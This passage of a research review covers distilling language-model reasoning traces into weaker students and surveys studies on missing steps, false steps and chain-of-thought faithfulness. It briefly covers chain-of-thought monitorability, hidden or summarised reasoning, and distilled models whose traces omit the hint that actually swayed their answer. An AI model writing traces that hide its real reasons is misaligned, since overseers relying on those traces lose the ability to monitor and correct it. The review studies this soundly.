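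The four most accurate models differ in how they write. The GPT-OSS models produce fairly short traces with the least repetition. Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B average between 3,783 and 4,767 tokens per trace, and 16% to 31% of their sentences nearly repeat an earlier one. Across the study, trace length and FOTU correlated at +0.68. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training for efficiency produced GPT-OSS-120B's condensed reasoning. If so, the omissions result more from how OpenAI trained the model than from how capable it is. Short traces are not always less useful, though. Gemma-3-12B averages only 686 tokens and still ranks above both GPT-OSS models.

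Models from the same family make a fairer comparison because their training is more alike. GPT-OSS-120B ranks two places below GPT-OSS-20B for usefulness, and Gemma-3-27B ranks one place below Gemma-3-12B. In the Qwen3 pair, the smaller model is more accurate and ranks one place lower. The more accurate model is therefore slightly less useful in all three families. That fits the comparison with human experts, but three small differences could easily be due to chance.

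Accuracy may also be a poor measure of strength here. The researchers stopped every model after 8,192 tokens, which probably kept the models with the longest traces from reaching some correct answers. This would lower models such as QwQ-32B and OpenReasoning-32B in the accuracy ranking but leave them high in usefulness, which would help create a negative correlation between the two.

The choice of problems also limits the result. Only problems that every model could solve counted towards transfer utility. This keeps the comparison fair, but it means the strongest models were working well within their ability, which is when a human expert would skip the most steps. A strong model may write out much more on problems near its limit.

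So strong models can leave weak readers without the help they need, and at least one model family seems to do so. The study doesn't show that models in general leave out more as they get stronger.

### What this means for a weaker checker

A weaker model may also have to judge whether a stronger one's answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by giving small models complete traces, some of them wrong. In one set of wrong traces, a larger model had inserted a false answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion. The other set came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed.

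Precision is the share of flagged traces that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong traces that the checker flagged. On MATH problems with planted errors, Phi-3-Mini found it easier to check traces from models with higher FOTU. The correlation with FOTU was 0.90 for precision and 0.62 for recall. On the LSAT puzzles, the correlation was 0.82 for precision, but there was no reliable link for recall.

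Missing steps could explain why precision depends more on FOTU. A checker that can't get from 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 to x = 4 in one step may flag a correct solution as wrong because it skips the steps between. Someone who relies on the checker will waste time on false alarms and may start to ignore its warnings.

F1 combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. With planted errors, Phi-3-Mini's F1 was 0.93 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.83 on GPT-OSS-120B's. With errors the two larger models made themselves, it was 0.80 and 0.47. The second comparison is less fair because the researchers couldn't match the difficulty of the errors, and a more accurate model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

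Fuller traces didn't help on the science questions. Once the researchers controlled for length, FOTU no longer predicted how well the checkers did. A small model can check a line of algebra against the line before it, but extra steps don't help it verify a chemistry fact it never learned.

Developers wouldn't detect the problem with the usual automatic scores. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with three existing reward models, trained to rate answers or reasoning steps. For individual traces, the scores had almost no correlation with FOTU, so a developer who chose demonstrations by these scores would not be selecting for ones that a weak reader could follow.

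They didn't test human readers, who might find a 5,000-token trace full of repetition harder to use than a short one with gaps. They also point out that their results are correlations, so raising a model's transfer utility might not make its work easier to check.

Developers can train a model to write more informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's output. This training made traces easier to monitor, even in a model whose reasoning had earlier been compressed. But a trace containing only "the answer will be 4" also reveals a lot about the output, so this reward alone wouldn't necessarily bring back the 14 and the 7.

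### Summaries in place of traces

Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning, as is true of many commercial models. These summaries omit steps that the developer removed on purpose, in addition to any that the model never wrote.

Developers do this partly to prevent distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces as a prime target for people who want to copy a model's abilities without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to alter traces so that a student model learns less from them.

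Suppose a model expands the bracket, goes back, writes the 14 and the 7, and checks its answer. A summary of this work might include only that the model isolated x and found 4. A student trained on such summaries would get something close to a textbook solution, with the search and some of the working removed. Adding detail to the summary wouldn't recover what the model did, because whoever added it would have to guess the missing steps.

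A summary may be easier to read than the full trace, but a person who sees only the summary can't tell whether a missing step was left out by the model or by the summary. If the summary left it out, she could find it in the full trace. If the model never wrote it, she has to work it out herself or ask the model, whose explanation may not match what it did, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a position paper, recommends that developers give outside parties access to reasoning traces and publish four indicators of how well the traces can be monitored. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed everything it recommends.

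### Telling a skipped step from a hard one

We can't tell from a low transfer utility whether the reader met a skipped step or a hard one, and the same is true of a low prefix recovery score. Comparing the effect of adding the missing lines with that of adding filler would help to separate the two in both cases.

To compare stronger and weaker models in this way, researchers could use problems for which a program knows every intermediate result, like Puduppully and colleagues' synthetic word problems. The writers should be models of different sizes from one family, with similar training and a generous token limit. The researchers would then:

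1. Collect correct solutions to the same problems from each model, and count the intermediate results missing from each.
2. Plant an error in half of the solutions, and have a weak checker judge them all.
3. Insert the missing results and test the checker again, with copies that only restate earlier lines as the comparison.

The count in the first step would show whether larger models leave out more, and the other steps would show whether the omissions matter. Suppose the checker judges 80% of the smallest model's solutions correctly and 65% of the largest model's. If inserting the missing results raises the second figure to nearly 80%, and restating earlier lines doesn't, skipped steps explain most of the difference. If the figure stays near 65%, the difference comes from something else, such as an unfamiliar method.

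Each problem would need to have only one reasonable method of solution. Otherwise a large model might take a different route, as Koedinger and Anderson's geometry solvers did, and the program would count steps as missing that were never part of the model's solution. People could also do the checking, which would show whether the lines that help a small model also help a human reader.

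## Does imitated reasoning stay correct and faithful?

A student model trained on a stronger model's traces writes its own traces, which a doctor, a monitor or an even smaller model may rely on. An answer key can only be used to check the final answer. To measure step correctness, a person, a program or another model has to judge each step. To measure faithfulness, someone has to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

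Suppose a student solves 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 by writing 2(x + 3) = 14, then x + 3 = 7, then x = 4, but also remarks that dividing by 2 first would have given a different x. The remark is false, but the solution doesn't depend on it, so checking the answer against a key wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Better answers with more false steps

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, checked the answers and reasoning steps of one student model, Qwen3-8B, before and after distillation from a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher wrote two traces for each of 10,178 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam. The researchers fine-tuned the student only on traces that ended in the right option.

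On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy with a single answer rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When it answered each question 64 times and only its most common choice was scored, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely.

The researchers split one trace per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, check them one at a time, with the question and the correct option provided. They told it to ignore tone and fluency and decide only whether the content was wrong. The error rates exclude steps it marked "uncertain". Two clinicians independently judged 450 of the steps without knowing which model had written them.

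| Judge | Student before (%) | Student after (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, all test questions | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| First clinician, 450 steps | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second clinician, 450 steps | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

Averaged question by question, Kimi's error rate rose by 16.1 points (95% interval 14.5 to 17.7). The clinicians found gaps of 13.0 and 12.9 points. So the student made more errors after imitating a teacher that made fewer errors than it did. Its average trace also got shorter, going from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each.

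A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong, so these rates overstate the share of false claims. In one example, both versions of the student chose the right option, but the distilled version treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it.

Two smaller judge models also found more errors after distillation, but their results are weak evidence because they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. Counting all those steps as correct would shrink their gaps to 1.6 and 0.25 points under the same instructions. Kimi's gap stays near 18 points whether its few uncertain steps count as right or wrong.

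### Style, right answers and the source of the gain

Distillation shifted the student's writing from numbered outlines towards smoother prose, and the new style could have biased the judge against it. Jiang and colleagues therefore had Kimi rewrite the original student's steps as prose and the distilled student's steps as outlines. On the first 500 questions, the distilled student's error rate was still 18.6 points higher than the original student's. When they hid the correct option from the judge, the gap was 14.2 points.

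Choosing only traces with right answers doesn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions where both versions of the student chose the right option, 22.1% of the original version's steps were wrong, compared with 37.5% of the distilled version's.

The student could improve its answers without learning much medicine. In the vote over 64 answers, 159 questions went from wrong to right and 40 went from right to wrong. In 123 of the 159, the right option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a modest shift in votes was enough. A trace can also wrongly rule out one option and still end on the right one.

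According to Jiang and colleagues, the student learns to write like an expert without the knowledge behind each claim. A teacher that rules out a disease because the patient lacks some symptom may know that the disease always causes it. The demonstration doesn't include that knowledge, so the student may learn to use the same wording to rule out diseases that don't always cause the missing symptom. Patel's model similarly wrote verdicts that didn't follow from its arithmetic.

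With a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, the gain in the vote and the increase in step errors were both smaller. The student reached 78.8% in the vote, and 41.1% of its steps contained errors.

### Where the pattern stops

The researchers repeated the audit with other students and other subjects. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions. Each accuracy figure below comes from one trace per question.

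| Student and test | Accuracy before → after (%) | Flawed steps before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |

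Mistral, by far the weakest student at the start, improved on both counts. Jiang and colleagues think the demonstrations taught it medicine that the other students already knew. But Kimi's verdict was "uncertain" for 14.9% of the distilled Mistral's steps and only 0.1% of the original's. If all those steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57% before and after distillation. So Mistral's steps may not have improved, though they clearly didn't get worse in the way the other students' did.

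On the science questions, where explanations were short and the student had little room to improve, its steps stayed about as accurate as before. On GSM8K, the student's errors rose, but the teacher's steps, with an 8.8% error rate, were already worse than the student's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence of whether a long explanation is true and the student is good enough to imitate the explanation. Their results fit this conclusion, though each of these cases differs from the main experiment in several ways.

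### Traces written towards a known answer

A small share of the training data accounts for part of the medical result. When the teacher kept getting a question wrong, the researchers showed it the correct option and asked it to reason towards that option. This produced 870 of the 20,356 traces (4.3%). When they retrained the student without these traces, the gap in step errors on the first 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. So about a quarter of the gap came from these traces, although the researchers trained each student only once and another run might give a different share.

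In mathematics, such traces can also make the answers worse. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 problems. It received only the problems for the first set. For the second, it also received the answers and had to write reasoning that led to them. The researchers kept only correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same model on each set.

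The model scored 95.2% on 500 competition problems before training. It scored 95.1% after training on solutions written without the answer, and 78.9% after training on solutions written with it. On the harder AIME problems, the two trained models scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Length doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy was still 95.0% after training on the first set of solutions cut to the length of the second.

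Seeing the answer did less harm than the instruction to argue towards it. When the model could see the answer but had to derive it first, the student trained on its solutions scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Solutions written towards the answer often stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, and the student trained on them learned to do the same. On new problems, it gave its final answer that early 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. It had practised explaining answers it already had, which helps little when it has to find one. Kim, Luo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained a model on answers it had written with a solution in view.

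Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. That may be why the medical student's answers improved even though some of its demonstrations had this flaw.

### Demonstrations with the words in the wrong order

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tested what students learn from deliberately damaged demonstrations by randomly shuffling the tokens of each explanation. It also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. The teacher was Mistral 7B, and the students had 2 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 2B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and simple science.

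| Training examples | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenbookQA (%) | QuaRel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68.5 | 58.2 | 73.4 |
| Explanation, then answer | 70.6 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 25.8 | 35.2 | 20.5 |
| Answer, then explanation | 72.6 | 68.9 | 78.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 71.1 | 67.3 | 76.5 |

A student that gives its answer before its explanation can't use the explanation to reach that answer at test time. Training on these explanations still helped, and the order of their words hardly mattered. A few tokens that the researchers picked for their influence on the answer worked about as well as the full text, while words chosen only for their similarity in meaning gave almost no gain. These students seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer.

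When the explanation comes first, a student trained on shuffled explanations writes shuffled text before answering. A score of 20.5% on QuaRel is far below the 50% expected from guessing, since each question has only two options. The student probably often failed to give a usable answer. When a mask symbol replaced many of the tokens in the explanations, students often kept writing mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

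So order matters when the student has to continue from its own reasoning. The experiment is weak evidence about long traces, because the explanations were a sentence or two and the questions needed little calculation.

### Wrong numbers and missing blocks

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged much longer traces. They took 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on altered versions. Training on the intact traces raised Qwen's average accuracy on four sets of problems from 54.2% to 66.3%. (The paper prints the first average as 56.7%, but the four scores average 54.2%.)

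They first changed the content of the steps:

- Traces that ended in a wrong answer gave 63.1%.
- Traces without words of hesitation, such as "wait", gave 63.0%.
- Traces with half of their digits replaced at random gave 64.2%, and with 70% replaced, 62.0%.
- Traces with every digit replaced gave 2.7%.

They then divided the traces into blocks, with a new block wherever the model changed direction or checked itself, and altered the order.

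| Change to the blocks | A third changed (%) | Two thirds (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with blocks from other problems | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps matters very little. The evidence for structure is good. Deleting blocks might do harm only because it shortens the traces, but replacing blocks mostly doesn't shorten them, and it did even more harm. After training on shuffled blocks, the student began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

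The conclusion about content is too strong. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% where it was left unchanged and 7% by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that can work out the right digit will therefore still learn to favour it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student has no digit to favour and accuracy collapses. The student can evidently average out random errors, but only if the right content appears more often than any particular error.

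The smaller differences are also unreliable. One of the four test sets, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, and three of those account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the student lost by training on wrong answers.

These deletions differ from the steps a human expert skips. A deleted block could be a whole attempt or a long check, and every altered trace still ended with a complete, clean solution. When the researchers deleted all the blocks, the student trained on that solution alone and did worse than before training. This suggests that the search for a solution is useful, as people who want demonstrations to include it would expect. The drop in performance from deleting lines in MetaMathQA is better evidence about missing calculations.

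### Later tests of wrong demonstrations

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested training on wrong answers on a larger scale. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 right solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones.

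On the training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 23.3 points after training on right solutions and by 21.5 after training on wrong ones, so the students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. Students also improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going.

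That seems right for these students, but "wrong" here refers only to the final answer. A 20-line solution may have 19 true lines and an error at the end. The experiment shows that filtering on final answers adds little in this setting, but it doesn't show what happens when most of the steps are false.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained student models on traces with false steps. Each question came with a passage of facts, and each trace named the type of question and the relevant fact. Both were right in one version of the training data and wrong in another, but the final answer was always right. Students with 1 to 2 billion parameters were not consistently less accurate after training on the false traces than after training on the correct ones.

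In one test question, a man worked for a university from 1965 to 1966, and the student model had to name his other employer at the time. A Llama student trained on traces that paired false steps with right answers gave his 1959 job at an air force college as the relevant fact, then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia. That answer can't have followed from the fact it gave. The training may have taught it to produce answers that don't depend on its written steps.

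These results are easier to reconcile if students mainly learn what their demonstrations have in common. Random digits and scattered slips differ from one trace to the next, so they largely cancel out, but habits such as announcing the answer early or naming an irrelevant fact before answering correctly recur throughout the training set. Checking only final answers is poorly suited to catching these habits.

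### Which sentences come from the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a way to trace the likely source of each sentence a distilled student writes on new problems. They feed the student's text into the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. Each model's score for a sentence is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the sentence's tokens. A sentence of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

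They then sort the sentences into four types:

- If all three scores are close, the sentence is "shared".
- If the teacher's score is clearly higher than the original student's, it is a "teacher" sentence.
- If the original student's score is clearly higher, it is a "student" sentence.
- If those two are close but the distilled student's score differs, usually because it is higher, the sentence is "boosted".

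In three open distilled models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models tended to analyse the question and plan. In the two models that DeepSeek distilled, teacher sentences were more common in right answers and boosted sentences in wrong ones. Distillation therefore seems to carry some of the teacher's behaviour over to new problems and to strengthen the student's existing habits, including some bad ones.

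Liu and colleagues tested whether teacher sentences help by choosing, from several solutions to each training problem, the solution with the most teacher sentences. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over choosing at random. But in the one setting where they also tried choosing the longest solution, that alone gave 1.7 of the 2.5 points, so most of the gain may have come from length.

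The method shows which model was likely to write a sentence, but not whether the sentence is true or affected the answer. A false medical claim in the teacher's style could easily count as a teacher sentence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a little evidence about how students use the text. After a 3-billion-parameter student trained on a teacher's traces, it paid more attention to the same key sentences as the teacher.

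### Effort in the wrong places

A student may copy the length of its teacher's traces without learning which problems need long ones. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the number of tokens models wrote on each problem with the time people took to solve it, across six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgements about causes.

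DeepSeek-R1's effort followed human difficulty fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. Six students distilled from it averaged only 0.34, while instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families, without this distillation, averaged 0.53. The students were still more accurate than those models, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

Hu and colleagues also report a "linear inflation law", under which distillation makes a model's output about 2.44 times as long, regardless of the problem's difficulty. They calculated this from each model's average tokens per correct answer, which can't show what happens on individual problems. Their correlations also count against the law, because multiplying the length of every trace by 2.44 would add the same amount to its logarithm and leave the correlation with human times at 0.53.

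The drop in correlation is better supported, though it comes from only six students. Also, problems that are hard for people need not be hard for a student. The result matters mainly because a reader might take a long trace as a sign that the problem was difficult.

### Whether students use the steps they write

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced the test of altering a reasoning trace to see whether the answer changes, but few researchers have applied it to the same student model before and after distillation.

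Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing faithfulness. They cut off each trace after every step, asked for an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of the option the student eventually chose. Before writing anything, the original student gave that option an average probability of 0.75, and the distilled student gave it 0.64. The lowest probability along the trace was 0.69 for the original student and 0.49 for the distilled student. The distilled student therefore depended somewhat more on what it wrote, even though more of its steps were false.

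But the change was small. The original student settled on its final option after an average of 1.35 steps, and the distilled student, whose traces had about seven steps, did so after 1.69. Most of the steps came after the choice, which may be another reason why so many could be false without making the answer wrong. Cutting a trace short also can't show which step mattered. That would require changing a single fact and seeing whether the student switched options.

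*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions, mostly of kinds where written reasoning helps little. Three student models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their first answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The distilled models were also much less certain before reasoning, so part of the difference may be that they are bad at answering without reasoning first. Their final answers were often no more accurate than those of the instruction-tuned models.

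The researchers also added misleading hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option. Sometimes a model switched to that option but did not cite the hint as its reason. In two of the distilled students, the probability of the suggested option still rose as they wrote traces that left out this reason. A trace can therefore help produce an answer even when it omits the reason the model chose it.

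Other evidence is less direct. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on particular question sets generally made its traces less faithful, but does not show that this fine-tuning used a teacher's traces. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) measures how often a small model gives the right answer with a wrong trace, and warns that models trained too briefly can get stuck in this state. The paper calls this unfaithfulness, although a wrong trace may still have produced the answer.

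Distillation can also aim for faithfulness. *SCOTT* (2023) trains the student partly on counterfactual reasoning, which is meant to make its answer follow from its explanation. After this training, changing the explanation affected the student's answers more, and accuracy stayed mostly the same.

### When the text itself matters

One could object that a trace only has to improve the answer. This is reasonable when people use only the answer and can either check it or know how often the model is right. If a program passes its tests, a false remark in the reasoning behind it wastes only a few tokens. Wadhwa's best student models gave their answers before any explanation, so nobody needed to read the explanation.

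A doctor who reads a diagnosis may need the explanation to be true as well as the diagnosis, because she may act on what it says about other diseases or tests. The distilled student's tone would give her little warning of errors, because it used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, although far more of its steps were wrong. A developer training another model on these traces also needs true steps, since the next student may repeat the errors.

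The most useful traces for training may also be the hardest to read. Bhambri and colleagues had 100 people rate four kinds of trace, 25 per kind. DeepSeek-R1's own traces produced the most accurate student models, but readers found them the least interpretable and rated the mental effort of reading them 4.59 out of 5. A developer could train on these long traces and show readers a separate explanation, but someone would have to check that explanation too.

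Someone who monitors a model for bad behaviour needs reasoning traces that the model actually used, even if they contain mistakes. Correct steps that the model ignored would not help.

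## How to build demonstrations for a weaker learner

Anyone who builds demonstrations has to decide whose steps to record, how to supply the missing ones, and when to start removing steps. These choices depend largely on what the expert can provide. A surgeon can answer questions about an operation, while a poker program gives only its moves. A language model will write as much as anyone asks for, but a weaker model may not be able to use what it writes.

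### Interviewing a human expert

Learners often can't tell why an expert acted just by watching. *Modeling Expertise*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, gives the example of a trainee learning to repair equipment. A warning light is flashing, a dial is off and a tone is sounding. The expert checks the power supply, swaps a board and resets a gauge. The trainee may conclude that each sign calls for a separate action. But the expert may have responded to the combination of signs, or recognised a type of fault that usually needs all three actions. All three explanations fit this case equally well, but they would lead the trainee to act differently when only two of the signs appear.

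One remedy is to have the expert think aloud. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the standard method, asked people to say whatever passed through their minds as they worked, without explaining it. An expert who does only this should solve the problem much as she would in silence, though a little more slowly. If she also has to give reasons, she starts thinking about things she otherwise wouldn't, which can change how she solves it. Explaining afterwards avoids that problem but relies on memory, and she may fill gaps with what she assumes she did.

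Thinking aloud is therefore a good way to record a search, including the dead ends and their order. It can't capture steps that no longer pass through the expert's working memory, and it often leaves out why she judged one approach better than another. In a lesson the chapter describes, the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld looked for the relation between the roots of two polynomials whose coefficients are in reverse order. He tried quadratic equations, saw nothing in their roots that would generalise, and moved on to linear equations, whose roots are reciprocals. For example, 2x + 6 = 0 gives −3, and 6x + 2 = 0 gives −1/3. A student who listens learns to try simpler cases, but not how Schoenfeld knew that the quadratic roots weren't worth pursuing.

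Cognitive task analysis, the kind of interview that drew extra steps out of the surgeons, goes after these judgements. In a version by the psychologist Gary Klein, the critical decision method, the interviewer concentrates on a case that was out of the ordinary and asks set questions about it. Such an interview might run as follows:

1. The expert chooses a difficult case that she handled herself and tells the story.
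2. The interviewer draws up a timeline and marks the points where she could have acted differently.
3. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what her goal was, what else she considered and why she rejected it.
4. The interviewer asks what a beginner might have done there, and what she would have done if one fact had been different.
5. The expert corrects the written account, and the interviewer compares it with accounts from other experts.

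Unusual cases are useful in interviews because experts can't handle them automatically. The chapter cites a 1989 study in which expert dermatologists recognised typical diseases faster than novices did, but took longer than novices on atypical ones. An algebra expert might solve 2(x + 3) + 4 = 18 without noticing how. Given 2(x + 3) + 4(x + 3) = 18, she may pause, see that the bracket can be treated as one object, and write 6(x + 3) = 18. The interviewer can then ask what made her decide not to expand the bracket.

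Because the interview still takes place afterward, the expert may reconstruct her reasoning, as Du and colleagues suspected their contest solvers did. Recording her as she thinks aloud on a new problem, then interviewing her with the recording at hand, would leave her less to reconstruct. Someone who learned the skill recently may be a better source for the small steps than a veteran, since Blessing and Dronek's students still seemed to go through every step they no longer wrote down.

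In cognitive apprenticeship, the expert thinks aloud while solving problems, wrong turns included, then coaches the learner through similar ones and gradually withdraws her help. The learner explains her own reasoning, compares it with the expert's and later sets her own problems. *Modeling Expertise* reports that one such programme greatly improved students' reading comprehension, but that nobody knew which parts of the method were responsible. It also notes that tutors often don't have a clear idea of what a student understands, which makes it hard to know how much help to withdraw.

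### Finding reasons for an expert's moves

A poker solver, a program that calculates how often to fold, call or raise in each situation, can't be interviewed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, have the student supply the reasons instead:

1. The student sees the situation and a rough description of the solver's choice, such as "fold often, call sometimes, raise never", and writes eight explanations.
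2. A scoring program shows the student each explanation without the description, and reads off the probabilities that the student now gives to each action.
3. The program compares these with the student's probabilities after four attempts at reasoning unaided.
4. It keeps up to two explanations that bring the student closer to the solver. Fine-tuning then trains the student to write the explanation followed by the solver's exact probabilities.

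The student also trains on writing the explanations from the description, and the whole process repeats for up to three rounds. The score for an explanation z of an action y in situation x is

Δ = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

If the student would fold with probability 0.3 after its own reasoning and 0.6 after reading the explanation, the score for folding is log 2, or about 0.69. When the solver mixes several actions, the program averages their scores, weighting each by the solver's probability for that action.

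In one example, the player's card doesn't match the card on the table, and the opponent has just bet. An explanation with a positive score includes the reasoning that the bet suggests a strong hand, and that an opponent would fold a weaker hand to a raise but stay in with a stronger one. An explanation that only restates the advice scores about zero or less.

The student was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how much a perfect opponent could gain against it, so 0 is best. In the "moves only" column, the student trained on the solver's probabilities with no reasoning. In the "own reasoning" column, it reasoned without seeing the solver's choice and trained on the attempts that came closest to that choice. Leduc is a simplified form of poker. The three-player version uses a related measure.

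| Game (number of situations) | Moves only | Own reasoning | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc (4,032) | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc (47,040) | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc (79,872) | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice (24,576) | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |
| Three-player Leduc (13,878) | 0.773 | 0.473 | 0.005 |

Reasons helped a great deal in three of the five games, but not in the two smaller versions of two-player Leduc, where the student could apparently memorise the moves. In Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion situations, the LeAct student beat the moves-only student by an average of 0.06 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet). It also stayed much closer to the solver than the others did on card ranks missing from its training, though still far from perfect.

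The results in robotics are mixed. The experts were commercial language models, and their successful runs at stacking cubes in a simulation served as demonstrations. LeAct lowered the average share of cubes that the student placed correctly from 54% to 35%, but raised it from 82% to 89% when only the best of 64 attempts at each task was counted. The training seems to have made the student's attempts more varied but less reliable, which is useful only if something can pick out the good ones.

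Choosing explanations by their score worked better than choosing them at random, so the selection contributes to the gain, but the explanations don't account for all of it. In a separate comparison on the 47,040-situation game, LeAct scored 0.16 when the student trained on the solver's exact probabilities and 1.06 when it trained on its own probabilities. The own-reasoning method scored 0.44 in its usual form. LeAct also needed stronger models to write the explanations that the student trained on before the first round.

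The expert did not use these reasons to choose its moves. A solver of this kind finds its probabilities by running through the game many times and adjusting them towards whatever would have won more. No step in that process interprets an opponent's bet, so an explanation that does so can't be a record of the solver's reasoning. The score shows only that an explanation is useful to this student.

An explanation could also be useful even if it is false, or if the student could not have thought of it before knowing the move. The mathematics behind LeAct includes a factor for the second possibility, but Yang and colleagues leave it out because it is hard to compute. If the method were applied to the bare demonstration "x = 4", the remark that such answers are usually small whole numbers might raise the student's probability for 4 from 0.05 to 0.2, a score of about 1.4. The remark would pass the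 filter unless two other explanations scored higher. This risk is real, because Lee and colleagues found that reasoning written to reach a known answer can make a student worse at mathematics, but the results on unseen cards suggest that many of the poker explanations carry over.

### Rewriting the student's own draft

When the teacher is a language model, the usual problem is text that doesn't suit the student, rather than too little text. In *Beyond the Answer*, from October 2026, the student first attempts each question four times. The researchers pick one attempt, preferring those with the right answer, and give it to a teacher model with the question and some source passages. If the attempt's answer is right, the teacher clarifies the reasoning. If it is wrong, the teacher also gets the correct answer and repairs the reasoning to support it.

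The teacher writes four versions of the draft. An untrained copy of the student then tries to answer the question after reading the draft, and again after reading each version. The researchers keep the text that leads it to the right answer with the most confidence.

The student model, Qwen3-8B, trained on questions from MuSiQue, which require several facts from the supplied passages. It was then tested on 1,000 questions from each of three sets, including two it had not trained on, 2Wiki and HotpotQA.

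| Training text | MuSiQue (%) | 2Wiki (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's drafts, unedited | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct drafts revised, wrong ones left alone | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| Teacher's text, written without the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Full method | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

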